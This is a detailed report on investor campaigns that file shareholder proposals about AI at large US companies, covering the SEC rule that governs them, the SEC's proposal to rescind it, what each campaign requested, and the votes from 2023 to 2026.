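# As You Sow and other investor campaigns on AI governance and data use

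## Who files AI proposals and how they reach a ballot

A shareholder proposal is a request, usually advisory, that a shareholder places on the ballot of a company's annual meeting. Since 2023 a handful of investors and advocacy groups have used such proposals to question large US companies about how they use artificial intelligence, what data they train it on, what harm it may cause and which directors are responsible for it. These filers include the California non-profit As You Sow, the investment firms Arjuna Capital and Trillium Asset Management, the non-profit Open MIC, the AFL-CIO union federation, members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) and the conservative National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC).

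AI proposals depend on a federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, which requires a company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. In September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule.

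AI proposals make up a small share of all shareholder proposals. Zepralka, Perry and colleagues at the law firm Mayer Brown counted 12 in the 2024 season, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, when shareholders submitted about 789 proposals on all subjects (*The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Another law firm, Gibson Dunn, counted only 9 in 2025 and 11 in 2026 (*Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Its count covers proposals on the development and use of AI, which probably leaves out some on data centres' energy use.

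### The proponents

The proponent is the shareholder, or the shareholder's representative, who files a proposal. As You Sow (2026) calls itself the country's leading shareholder representative, and it files mainly on behalf of investors who authorise it in writing. Its stated aim is to promote environmental and social corporate responsibility. The issues it listed in September 2026 include climate change, ocean plastics and workplace diversity, but not AI.

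Arjuna Capital and Trillium are investment managers that file proposals using shares they manage for clients. Both sell sustainable investing and treat pressing companies on social and environmental risks as part of looking after clients' money. Open MIC, which manages no money, organises shareholders of media and technology companies, who then file proposals using their own shares. It aims to make those companies more accountable for their effects on the public.

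The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, files proposals through the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which invest retirement money. The advisory firm Segal Marco has handled filings for the funds. The AFL-CIO (2026) describes the proposals it supports as a "worker-owner view of value". In *A Human Rights Due Diligence Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, AFL-CIO official Brandon Rees explained that the funds' purpose on AI is to have companies use it to improve their employees' decisions rather than replace them, and to have unions negotiate how it enters the workplace.

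The ICCR is a coalition of religious and other investors who want companies to answer for their social and environmental conduct. Its members file proposals using their own shares, often with one lead filer and several co-filers, so an "ICCR proposal" is a proposal by one or more members. The NLPC, which CIO Dive calls a conservative non-profit, files as a shareholder itself and says it aims to promote ethics in public life. It has little in common politically with the other filers, but it uses the same rule. Its AI proposals concern how companies obtain their training data.

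### From filing to vote

Filing a proposal requires only a small shareholding. The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach these sums. Each may submit one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the supporting statement. The company must normally receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. An individual who works through a representative must also sign a document naming the representative, the company, the meeting and the topic.

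The filer must offer the company times to discuss the proposal, in a meeting or call, between 10 and 30 days after submitting it. If the company promises enough, the filer withdraws the proposal under a withdrawal agreement, and shareholders never vote on it. According to Gibson Dunn, filers withdrew 13% of all proposals in 2025 and 7% in 2026, though the firm warns that the 2026 figure may miss some agreements. A list of votes therefore leaves out some of the cases in which companies conceded the most.

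A company that wants to leave a proposal out must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement, and must send the proponent a copy. The rule allows exclusion on 13 substantive grounds. Companies most often argue that the proposal deals with "ordinary business operations", which are left to management, or that they have already substantially done what it asks. The company bears the burden of proof. Until November 2025, companies usually combined this notice with a no-action request, which asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action over the omission. The staff's answer was not binding, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), but it strongly influenced which proposals reached a vote.

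A proposal that survives goes into the proxy statement, where the board may argue against it. Proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, then recommend to institutional investors how to vote. Proponents also campaign for votes. In 2025 As You Sow and the NLPC each published 25 letters to fellow shareholders through the SEC's filing system, more than any other filer in Gibson Dunn's count. In January 2026 SEC staff stopped accepting such letters from anyone who owns $5 million or less of the company's shares, and neither group appears among the most frequent filers of 2026.

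The proponent or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and there is no good cause, the proponent may lose access to that company's ballot for two calendar years. The vote is nearly always advisory, so the board does not have to comply even if a majority supports the proposal. Proponents word their proposals as requests because state law gives boards the power to run companies, and the SEC has long held that proposals that order a board to act are generally improper.

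The result does have one hard consequence, because it determines whether the proposal can come back. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject matter as one it included within the preceding five calendar years, if the most recent vote took place within the preceding three calendar years and support in that vote was:

- less than 5% of the votes cast, if shareholders had voted on the matter once;
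- less than 15%, if they had voted on it twice;
- less than 25%, if they had voted on it three or more times.

Only the latest vote counts toward the resubmission thresholds, so a good early result does not protect a campaign whose support later falls. The thresholds apply to a proposal's subject, regardless of who files it, so a poor vote for one group can block a similar request from another. The restriction ends after three calendar years without a vote.

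### Apple and Disney in 2024, Amazon in 2026

The AFL-CIO funds brought the first big test of whether AI belonged on the ballot. In autumn 2023 they asked Apple and Disney for reports on their use of AI, and New York City pension funds co-filed at Disney. Both companies tried to exclude the proposal as ordinary business.

In a letter the SEC (2024) published with its ruling, Apple's lawyers at Gibson Dunn argued that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, so the requested report could reach into research, supply chains, finance and personnel. They pointed out that SEC staff had previously let companies exclude proposals about "smart" electricity meters and fuel-cell vehicles, on the ground that the choice of technology belongs to management. They also argued that ethical guidelines and the treatment of workers were ordinary business, and that a report this broad would micromanage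 the company. Disney made much the same points in its own letter, which the SEC (2024) also released.

On 3 January 2024 the staff rejected both companies' requests. The staff wrote that each proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not seek to micromanage. The replies give no further reasoning, but under guidance from 2021 the staff were to consider whether a proposal raised issues "with a broad societal impact", regardless of how much the issue mattered at the particular company. Under that test, the rulings would also support similar proposals at many companies other than Apple and Disney.

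Shareholders voted on the proposal at Apple. The AFL-CIO funds withdrew their proposals at Disney and Comcast, according to the Canadian investor organisation SHARE. In The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024), Rees had suggested that the rulings could lead to agreements. A company that has just failed to keep a proposal off its ballot has an obvious reason to negotiate, though nobody can prove that the ruling influenced Disney.

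The staff withdrew the guidance behind those rulings in February 2025. That November it stopped answering almost all exclusion requests for the season, citing the backlog from a government shutdown and the volume of existing guidance. A company could still obtain a letter of no objection by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff based its reply on that declaration alone, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). The staff refused 89 of the 290 requests it answered in 2025 and none in 2026.

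In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed on five, proponents withdrew three, and the remaining four went to a vote (Glass Lewis, *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). One of the four concerned how Amazon would meet its climate commitments given the power demand of AI data centres. Amazon had tried to exclude it that January (Rinkerman, *AI Proxy Wars*, 2025). In 2026 Amazon moved to exclude seven proposals, and shareholders voted on none of them.

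Seven proposals at one company are weak evidence, and some of them may have been withdrawn. Across the market, companies filed about half as many exclusion requests as in 2025, while the share of proposals they excluded rose only from 25% to 26%. Gibson Dunn found only two attempts to exclude an AI proposal in 2026, and Zepralka and colleagues calculate that on average about 90% of AI proposals have reached a vote each year since 2024. The change is that once a company has decided to exclude a proposal, only a court can now rule on the proponent's challenge.

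Proponents sued six companies in the 2026 season and settled with three. Judges decided the other three cases, and proponents won one, against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. As You Sow lost its bid for an emergency order against the insurer Chubb, which had excluded a proposal on climate-related losses. Trillium used a different tactic against BJ's, which had excluded its proposal on greenhouse gas emissions. It told BJ's that it would put forward several proposals under the company's bylaws and solicit votes for them itself, and the two reached an agreement. An investment manager can make that threat credibly, much more so than someone with $2,000 in shares.

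The proxy adviser ISS warned that it might treat an exclusion without a "clear and compelling" explanation as a governance failure, but it did not oppose any director on that ground. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins took the season as proof that the staff's role had been unnecessary. *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell, 2026) reports that he cited the steady exclusion rate and the low number of lawsuits, which was six. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped responding to exclusion requests altogether, and it no longer issues letters of no objection. Companies must still notify the SEC of the proposals they exclude.

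### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

A month later, on 16 September, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule itself, mainly for a legal reason. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies solicit proxies, which authorize someone else to cast a shareholder's votes. The SEC's current view is that this power does not let it decide which matters shareholders may vote on, because that is up to the state where a company is incorporated. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that changing the ownership thresholds or clarifying the exclusions would only keep the SEC involved in matters of state law. He denies wanting to silence shareholders and expects states, which compete for companies, to create their own systems. The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026),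 adds policy reasons, including that a federal rule has held back the development of state law.

The legal claim reverses a position that the SEC held for more than eighty years. The agency originally reasoned that a company misleads its shareholders if it solicits their votes while concealing a proposal that it knows someone will raise. That reasoning treats the rule as a disclosure requirement, which is clearly within the SEC's authority, and in 1947 a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's power to issue it. But the rule has since acquired ownership tests and exclusions that have no basis in state law, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that it does not fit neatly into either category, so the SEC's argument is serious but open to dispute.

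As You Sow objected on 1 September, before the SEC had published its text, so its statement does not address the question of authority. The group instead argued from consequences, warning that without a federal minimum, shareholders would depend on each company to create a process voluntarily. Its chief executive, Andrew Behar, called the rule "the basic plumbing" of accountability, and his colleague Danielle Fugere contrasted the small cost of printing a proposal with the cost of risks that boards ignore.

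In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points for investors who oppose rescission, McRitchie (2026) criticizes the SEC's cost-benefit analysis. The Commission estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, and assigns no dollar value to any benefit. McRitchie cites research associating the passage of a governance proposal with a 1.3% abnormal share return. This is a fair reply to an analysis that counts only costs, but the research applies poorly to AI proposals because none has passed.

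The gains and losses would not follow party lines, because the NLPC would lose the same guaranteed place on the ballot as As You Sow. For most large companies, whether a proposal reaches the ballot would depend on Delaware law, since about 65% of the S&P 500 were chartered there in 2024. Atkins has suggested that advisory proposals, which include almost all AI proposals, may not be a proper subject for a vote under that law. A companion amendment would also weaken Trillium's alternative by letting management cast the proxies it holds against a proposal missing from its own card, unless the individual shareholder ticks a box to prevent it.

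The comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and as of early December the Commission had not taken its final vote. McRitchie thinks the vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. Rule 14a-8 remains in force until the vote.

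## What each campaign asked companies to do

As You Sow's AI proposals are about climate change, specifically the oil that AI helps companies extract and the electricity that data centres use. The other filers have asked about false information, training data, jobs and how customers use AI. Nearly all the filers ask companies to publish a report.

### AI tools for oil and gas companies

As You Sow filed proposals at Microsoft in 2024 and 2025 for two former employees, Will and Holly Alpine. Will had managed responsible AI products there, and Holly had founded a community sustainability programme. According to As You Sow's *Microsoft Faces Shareholder Vote Over Controversial Role in Producing Advanced Technologies* (2024), they spent years at the company showing executives research on the climate impact of its oil and gas deals.

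In their second proposal, which appears in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), they asked the company to report on the climate and financial risks of supplying AI and other advanced technology for oil and gas production, but not to stop supplying it.

The Alpines' argument starts from Microsoft's aim to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. Both that target and the company's reporting exclude emissions from the oil that customers produce with Microsoft's tools. The Alpines cite a 2022 study that put Microsoft's share of the oil and gas industry's cloud contracts at nearly 60%. They also cite "independent analyses" which found that just two of these contracts had a greater emissions impact than Microsoft's whole footprint, including suppliers and products. The footnote gives only the website of Enabled Emissions,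 the campaign Holly Alpine founded, so the claim needs better support.

The financial argument is that Microsoft exposes itself to accusations of greenwashing and ties a growing business to an industry in long-term trouble. As You Sow's *Microsoft AGM* (2025) also points out that Google has committed not to build custom AI algorithms for oil and gas extraction.

Microsoft's board replied that carbon accounting standards do not require companies to report the emissions their products enable, and that a report on one narrow group of customers would be a special case. It said the company already discloses material financial risks, but did not claim that it already published the requested information. The board added that the same tools also make oil workers safer, cut energy use and help to develop low-carbon fuels. It referred shareholders to the Energy Principles that guide Microsoft's work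 with the industry.

Will Alpine had answered that last point a year earlier. He said that the principles include no test of whether an oil company's net-zero commitment is sound, and that many such commitments leave out the emissions from burning the fuel. The board is right about reporting standards, but the Alpines' complaint is that those standards omit the largest effect. Their financial case is weaker because the proposal doesn't estimate what Microsoft earns from oil and gas companies, so shareholders could not judge whether the risk mattered to a business with $281.7 billion in annual revenue.

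### Electricity for data centres

In 2026 As You Sow turned to the companies' own energy use. It asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet each to report on how they will meet their climate commitments "given the massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres, according to *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026). Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a workers' group, had already made this request in the same words in the 2025 proposal that Amazon tried to exclude. The advocacy group Majority Action filed that proposal on the workers' behalf.

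As You Sow, Trillium, Mercy Investment Services and the Presbyterian Church (USA) filed the 2026 proposals. As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech’s AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026) lists all four without matching them to companies. As You Sow's *Amazon.com Inc* (2025) lists Mercy among the lead filers at Amazon.

The four filers argue that technology companies are taking whatever power they can get, including from new gas plants that will run for decades. All three companies have reported rising emissions linked to electricity, and Meta's rose by nearly 150% between 2019 and 2024. The filers also argue on commercial grounds that communities increasingly reject data centres that come with new power plants. Katie Carter of the Presbyterian Church said companies that pair data centres with local clean energy would win approval faster.

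All three boards replied that their existing climate disclosures were enough. Jill Fisch, a law professor Raimonde interviewed, thought the problem went beyond disclosure. In her view, it is bad governance for a board to claim to be committed to net zero while building plants that make the climate problem worse.

As You Sow's goal is also more ambitious than its request. Kelly Poole, who coordinates its climate and energy work, wants the companies to commit to no new fossil fuel plants for data centres, but a company could publish the report without making that commitment. In 2025 As You Sow had asked Meta for something closer to that goal, a plan to produce new renewable capacity, or equivalent emissions cuts, to match the growth in its data centres' energy demand.

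The NLPC saw the same conflict between AI and climate pledges. In a proposal for Amazon's 2026 meeting, it asked the company to summarize its spending on its Climate Pledge since 2019 and the board's efforts to re-evaluate the pledge given AI's energy needs (NLPC, 2025). As You Sow wants Amazon to keep the pledge, while the NLPC's requests suggest that the company should consider giving it up.

As of September 2025, none of that year's resolutions in As You Sow's public tracker, *Current Resolutions*, concerned AI oversight or training data. Two bear on AI, one about Microsoft's oil and gas customers and the other about Meta's data centres, and As You Sow lists both under climate headings. In early 2026, the only resolution listed in its *Posts tagged ai* was the Amazon data-centre proposal. On this evidence, As You Sow runs a climate campaign that has extended to AI companies, and it has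 left data use to others.

### Misinformation and training data

Arjuna Capital and Open MIC brought proposals on misinformation to Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, with the campaign group Ekō and Azzad Asset Management as partners. Microsoft's shareholders voted first, and Open MIC and its partners filed there again in July 2024. The NLPC put its proposal on training data to Microsoft's shareholders in 2024 and 2025. The two requests match almost clause for clause:

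| | Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō at Meta, 2024 | NLPC at Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Risks to operations, finances and public welfare | Risks to operations, finances and public welfare |
| Source of the risk | The company's role in facilitating misinformation and disinformation through generative AI | "real or potential unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training AI |
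| Response to describe | Steps the company "plans to take to remediate those harms" | Steps the company "takes to mitigate those risks" |
| Evidence of success | How it "will measure the effectiveness of such efforts" | How it "measures the effectiveness of such efforts" |
| Timing | Within a year, then annually | Within a year, then annually |

The two proposals are too similar for the overlap to be chance. Arjuna's group reached Microsoft's ballot first, so the NLPC probably adapted that group's text. The small differences in wording change the request slightly. Arjuna's group treats the harm as real and asks for future remedies, while the NLPC also covers potential misuse and asks what the company does now.

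The campaigns' arguments for the request reflect their politics. In Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, Ekō's Christina O'Connell complained that Meta had approved AI-generated election ads inciting violence against non-Hindu voters, despite its own policies. Her side wants companies to prove they enforce their rules against harmful content.

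The NLPC worries about privacy, copyright and the government. The NLPC's *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024) notes that a former director of the National Security Agency sits on the board of OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. It warns that intelligence agencies might try to influence AI developers as, in its account, they had influenced Twitter by flagging posts as "misinformation". The NLPC therefore distrusts the term "misinformation", which the other campaign relies on.

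In 2025 Ridgeline Research, acting for the American Conservative Values ETF, made a third proposal at Microsoft, requesting a report on AI bias against religious and political views. It criticised Microsoft's restrictions on "misinformation" and "hate speech" as vague and open to abuse. If Microsoft filtered its AI's output more strictly to satisfy Arjuna's group, it would add to the fund's objections.

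The NLPC also tells investors that privacy could be profitable. It cites a forecast that generative AI will be a $1.3 trillion market by 2032, so a small gain in market share would be worth tens of billions of dollars. It relies on research by the consultancy McKinsey to connect privacy with market share, but the passage it quotes also includes evidence against that connection, since many consumers set their privacy concerns aside when a product is important enough to them.

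Microsoft replied in 2025 that the law would soon cover most of what the NLPC wanted. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California was about to require something similar. The board said Microsoft trains on public web pages, except those behind paywalls and those whose owners have opted out. It said the company also uses licensed archives, synthetic data, human feedback and data from some consumer services, but no data from its business customers' services. It added that OpenAI is a separate organisation that manages its own data.

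This answers much of the NLPC's complaint that Microsoft discloses too little, but it does not explain how Microsoft measures whether its safeguards work, which the NLPC also requested. The point about OpenAI is weak too, because Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models and the New York Times has sued both companies for copyright infringement.

Alphabet received the same request in 2026, with "deployment" added to development and training. PRI, a UN-backed investor network, lists the proposal in its database as *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* but does not name the filer. The supporting statement cites a European inquiry into one of Alphabet's AI models and Google's settlement over tracking people in private browsing mode.

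### Workers and performers

The AFL-CIO funds asked for less analysis than Arjuna or the NLPC. In 2024 they asked Apple to report on how it uses AI in its business and on any ethical guidelines it has adopted, according to PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*. Their request to Netflix also covered the board's role in overseeing AI, according to PRI's *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC*. Neither request mentions measuring risk or the effectiveness of safeguards.

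The campaigners list biased employment decisions, mass layoffs, loss of privacy and fake media in elections among the harms of AI. They suggest the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a model for guidelines. They tell investors that such guidelines can prevent expensive labour disputes, citing the 2023 Hollywood strikes, when writers and performers stopped work partly over AI.

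The union makes its firmest demands only in the supporting statements. It argues there that companies should not train AI on copyrighted works, or on performers' voices and likenesses, without transparency, consent and payment, and should not use AI to replace the creative work of professional writers. Apple or Netflix could have met the proposal's request without accepting either principle, even by reporting that it had no guidelines.

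Apple had told the SEC that the request was too broad. PRI also published the reasoning of Candriam, an asset manager that supported the proposal. Candriam accepted that Apple's guidelines broadly covered the social issues the union had raised, but thought they did not specifically address the harm AI could do.

### How customers use Microsoft's AI

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, has led a campaign asking Microsoft to report on its human rights due diligence, the checks a company uses to find and prevent harm to people's rights. The report would assess how well these checks prevent, identify and address customers' use of AI and cloud services in violation of human rights or the laws of war. About 60 shareholders filed the proposal in 2025 and 56 in 2026. ICCR (2025) lists the earlier proposal in its database.

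In 2025 the filers relied mainly on reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's services in attacks on Palestinians. They also cited Chinese start-ups that had taken part in a Microsoft programme and later worked with police in Xinjiang. Microsoft had reviewed the allegations about the Israeli military and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

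Microsoft's board called the requested report redundant, citing the company's human rights reports, its impact assessments by outside experts and its membership of the Global Network Initiative, whose independent assessors examine how technology companies protect free expression and privacy. The board also cited the company's conduct over Israel as evidence that its process worked. After The Guardian published new allegations in August 2025, Microsoft opened a second review and disabled some of the services it provided to the Israeli defence ministry.

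The filers drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In the 2026 text, published by the Catholic social justice group IPJC (2026), they point out that a newspaper found the misuse after Microsoft's own review had missed it. The board's example shows that Microsoft can address misuse once someone else has exposed it, but the filers have the better argument on whether Microsoft can identify misuse by itself. The Global Network Initiative's assessments do not solve this problem, because they concern expression and privacy, while the proposal also covers conduct in war.

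Microsoft published a summary of the second review in June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticises it for leaving out the method, for not stating whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets, and for promising improvements without deadlines. The 2026 proposal, on which shareholders vote on 8 December, also raises US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance.

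The proposal also has opponents outside the company. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), campaigns against what it regards as anti-Israel activism by shareholders. ADL (2025) said the 2025 proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and that it demanded due diligence targeting one conflict. Most of the proposal's supporting evidence does concern that conflict, but the request names no country and would cover every customer. The filers mention the boycott campaign against Microsoft as a risk to the company. Members of the Jewish Investor Network co-filed the proposal in 2026 and said their Jewish values led them to support it.

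Another 2025 proposal at Microsoft, from the individual shareholder Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo, concerned data centres in countries with poor human rights records, mainly Saudi Arabia. The board answered that independent experts had assessed the Saudi project and that Microsoft limits services or customers where the risks are high. Amazon also received a request to report whether its AI sales match its published Responsible AI Approach, but PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* records that the company left the request off the ballot.

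### Reports and board duties

Boards usually answer that they already report enough, which is easy to say when the request is for a report. Microsoft publishes so much about responsible AI, human rights and sustainability that it could cite existing documents in response to almost any new request. Arjuna's group, the NLPC and the Sacred Heart sisters tried to avoid that answer by asking for evidence that safeguards work. Microsoft's 2025 replies to the NLPC and the sisters describe its policies and reviews at length but include almost no results that would let shareholders judge them.

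Shareholders can instead ask a company to change its directors' duties, for example by making a board committee responsible for AI. The Netflix proposal asked only for a description of the board's existing role. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) found some proposals on board oversight of AI in each year, though most AI proposals dealt with social issues such as human rights and labour.

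A board cannot meet a request for committee oversight by publishing another document, though it can reply that a committee already does the work. Investors who would accept more disclosure may also not want to tell directors how to organise themselves. As You Sow made a similar request on another subject in 2025, when it asked Berkshire Hathaway to designate a board committee to oversee diversity and inclusion across its companies.

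## How shareholders voted

Shareholders have rejected every AI proposal in these campaigns. The AFL-CIO funds came closest to a majority, with 43.3% at Netflix in 2024, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024). As You Sow's best result was 18.4%, which it won with its partners at Amazon in 2026. Its two proposals on oil and gas at Microsoft each won less than 10%.

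The table shows the votes for each proposal as a percentage of all votes cast for or against it. Meta's results for 2024 and 2026 come from the counts in its *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and Microsoft's 2025 results come from Microsoft (2025). The figures for Amazon and for Meta in 2025 come from Glass Lewis. Alphabet's 2025 counts are from TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*, and its 2026 counts are from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data vendor sec-api.

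| Proponent | Company | Subject | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As You Sow | Microsoft | AI tools for oil and gas | 9.7% (2024), 8.8% (2025) |
| Majority Action in 2025, As You Sow and partners in 2026 | Amazon | Data centres and climate commitments | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
| Trillium (lead filer in 2026) | Alphabet | Climate commitments, tied to data centres in 2026 | 8.2% (2025), 7.4% (2026) |
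| As You Sow and partners | Meta | Data centres and climate commitments | 6.9% (2026) |
| Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō | Microsoft | AI misinformation | 21.2% (2023) |
| Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō | Meta | AI misinformation | 16.7% (2024) |
| Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō | Alphabet | AI misinformation | 17.6% (2024) |
| Vancity, a Canadian investment manager | Alphabet | AI misinformation | 9.3% (2026) |
| NLPC | Microsoft | Training data | 36.2% (2024), 13.4% (2025) |
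| NLPC | Meta | Training data | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| NLPC | Alphabet | Training data | 12.4% (2025), 12.3% (2026) |
| AFL-CIO funds | Apple | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 37.5% (2024) |
| AFL-CIO funds | Netflix | Use of AI, guidelines and board oversight | 43.3% (2024) |
| Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and co-filers | Microsoft | Human rights due diligence | 26.3% (2025) |
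| Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo | Microsoft | Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% (2025) |
| Mercy Investment Services | Meta | Human rights effects of AI-targeted advertising | 14.5% (2024) |
| SHARE, for a church pension plan | Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% (2026) |
| Ridgeline Research | Microsoft | AI bias against religious and political views | 0.7% (2025) |

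Microsoft's 2025 meeting offers the fairest comparison between campaigns, because the same shareholders voted on all the proposals and no founder held extra votes. Both human rights proposals won more than a quarter of the votes, about three times As You Sow's share. The sisters and their co-filers together owned about $80 million of Microsoft shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Investors outside the campaign cast almost all of the more than 1.3 billion votes for their proposal.

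The gap in support between the NLPC and Ridgeline, both right-wing filers, suggests that many investors gave more weight to the request than to the filer's politics. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* records that three European investors, Anima, VidaCaixa and Thematics, declared in advance that they would support the NLPC's 2024 proposal at Microsoft. The same three backed As You Sow's proposal, according to PRI's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas*. Anima explained both votes in similar terms, saying a report would help investors assess how Microsoft manages the risk. The NLPC may well have won votes that Ridgeline could not because its proposal was worded neutrally, while Ridgeline's complained about censorship.

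Proposals to change directors' duties won little support, regardless of who filed them. The AFL-CIO won 43% of the vote at Netflix by asking for a report, but its 2024 request that Amazon create a board committee on AI and human rights was among the least popular AI proposals of the year. So was Trillium's request that Alphabet's audit committee take formal responsibility for AI, according to Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien (2024) in *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*. They think investors found such requests too prescriptive. SHARE proposed the same idea at Alphabet two years later and won 3.7%, which is consistent with that explanation.

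### Independent support at Meta and Alphabet

Official results at Meta and Alphabet understate outside investors' support for shareholder proposals, because both companies have dual-class shares. Glass Lewis puts the founders' share of the votes in 2026 at 60.8% at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, so no proposal can pass without their support. Comparing these results with Amazon's requires an estimate of independent support, which excludes the votes of founders and other insiders.

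Take the climate proposal at Meta in 2026. Shareholders cast 342.6 million votes for it and 4,612.5 million against, which gives the official 6.9%. Owners of Class B shares, the kind with ten votes each, brought 342.3 million shares to the meeting, worth 3,423 million votes. If all of those went against the proposal, everyone else cast 1,189.5 million votes against it, and independent support was:

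342.6 ÷ (342.6 + 1,189.5) = 22.4%

By the same method, the NLPC's proposal at Meta won 33.0%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support of 22.6% for the climate proposal and 37.6% for the NLPC's, counting abstentions in the total.

A quicker method is to divide the official result by the share of votes that the founders do not hold, but this gives figures that are too low because it assumes that every shareholder voted. It puts support for the climate proposals at 17.6% at Meta and 15.7% at Alphabet, close to Amazon's 18.4%, and support for the NLPC's proposals at about 26% at both Meta and Alphabet. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of all possible votes, but many outside shares did not vote, so Class B shares made up about 69% of the votes on the climate proposal and the method removes too few votes.

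The subtraction is imprecise because neither company publishes results by share class. This matters little at Meta, which reports how many Class B shares took part, because Zuckerberg controls nearly all of them. Alphabet's Class B shares have more owners, and the estimate assumes that all of them voted against. Subtracting only the votes of its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, lowers the result to about 19% for the climate proposal and 31% for the NLPC's. Even then, the climate proposal did about as well among Alphabet's other shareholders as it did at Amazon, and the NLPC's proposal did much better than the climate proposal did at either company.

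Open MIC's estimates for 2024 are higher still. It announced that the misinformation proposal had won a majority of independent votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. These estimates are higher mainly because its proposals won far more of the official vote, around 17% at both companies, compared with about 7% for the climate proposals in 2026. Another reason is that its Meta figure matches the full subtraction of Class B votes, not the quick method.

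Open MIC has also published two different figures for Meta. It first gave 53.6%, then its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gave 56.3%, and a later statement again gave 53.6%. Meta's official counts produce 53.6%. They also produce the 84% that the 2024 release with the 56.3% figure reports for a proposal to end dual-class voting, so 56.3% is probably a typo that swaps the 3 and the 6.

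Other campaigns also face companies where insiders or one large shareholder can outweigh other investors. The proposal with the lowest support in Cavé and colleagues' survey came from New York City's pension funds at Paramount, where one shareholder held 77% of the shares. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, who co-filed the human rights proposal at Microsoft, also asked the data analysis company Palantir for a human rights impact assessment. They say that 56% of non-insider investors backed the request, but do not explain how they calculated that figure.

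### The fall in support since 2024

Glass Lewis reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Cavé and colleagues' count of only three AI proposals that won more than 20% that year, all at other companies (Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros.). Glass Lewis must have counted different proposals, and it does include some only indirectly related to AI. Support for proposals directly about AI probably fell less after 2024 than its averages suggest.

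Average support fell further in 2026 because the mix of proposals changed. That year's average matches the average of ten results: the three climate proposals, the NLPC's two, Vancity's, a request for a data protection assessment of Meta's chatbots (6.6%), and three that won very little support. Those three were SHARE's proposal, one from the investment firm Inspire Investing on AI's water use at Alphabet (1.5%), and one for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon (0.001%). Without those three, the average is 10.1%, slightly above the year before. Proposals resubmitted in 2026 kept most of their support. Support for the NLPC's proposals moved by less than half a percentage point at Meta and Alphabet, and the climate proposal at Amazon lost 1.7 points.

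A changed mix cannot explain everything that happened after 2024, though. Arjuna and Open MIC's misinformation proposal won 17.6% of the vote at Alphabet that year, according to PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*. Vancity's similar request there won 9.3% in 2026, a fall of nearly half.

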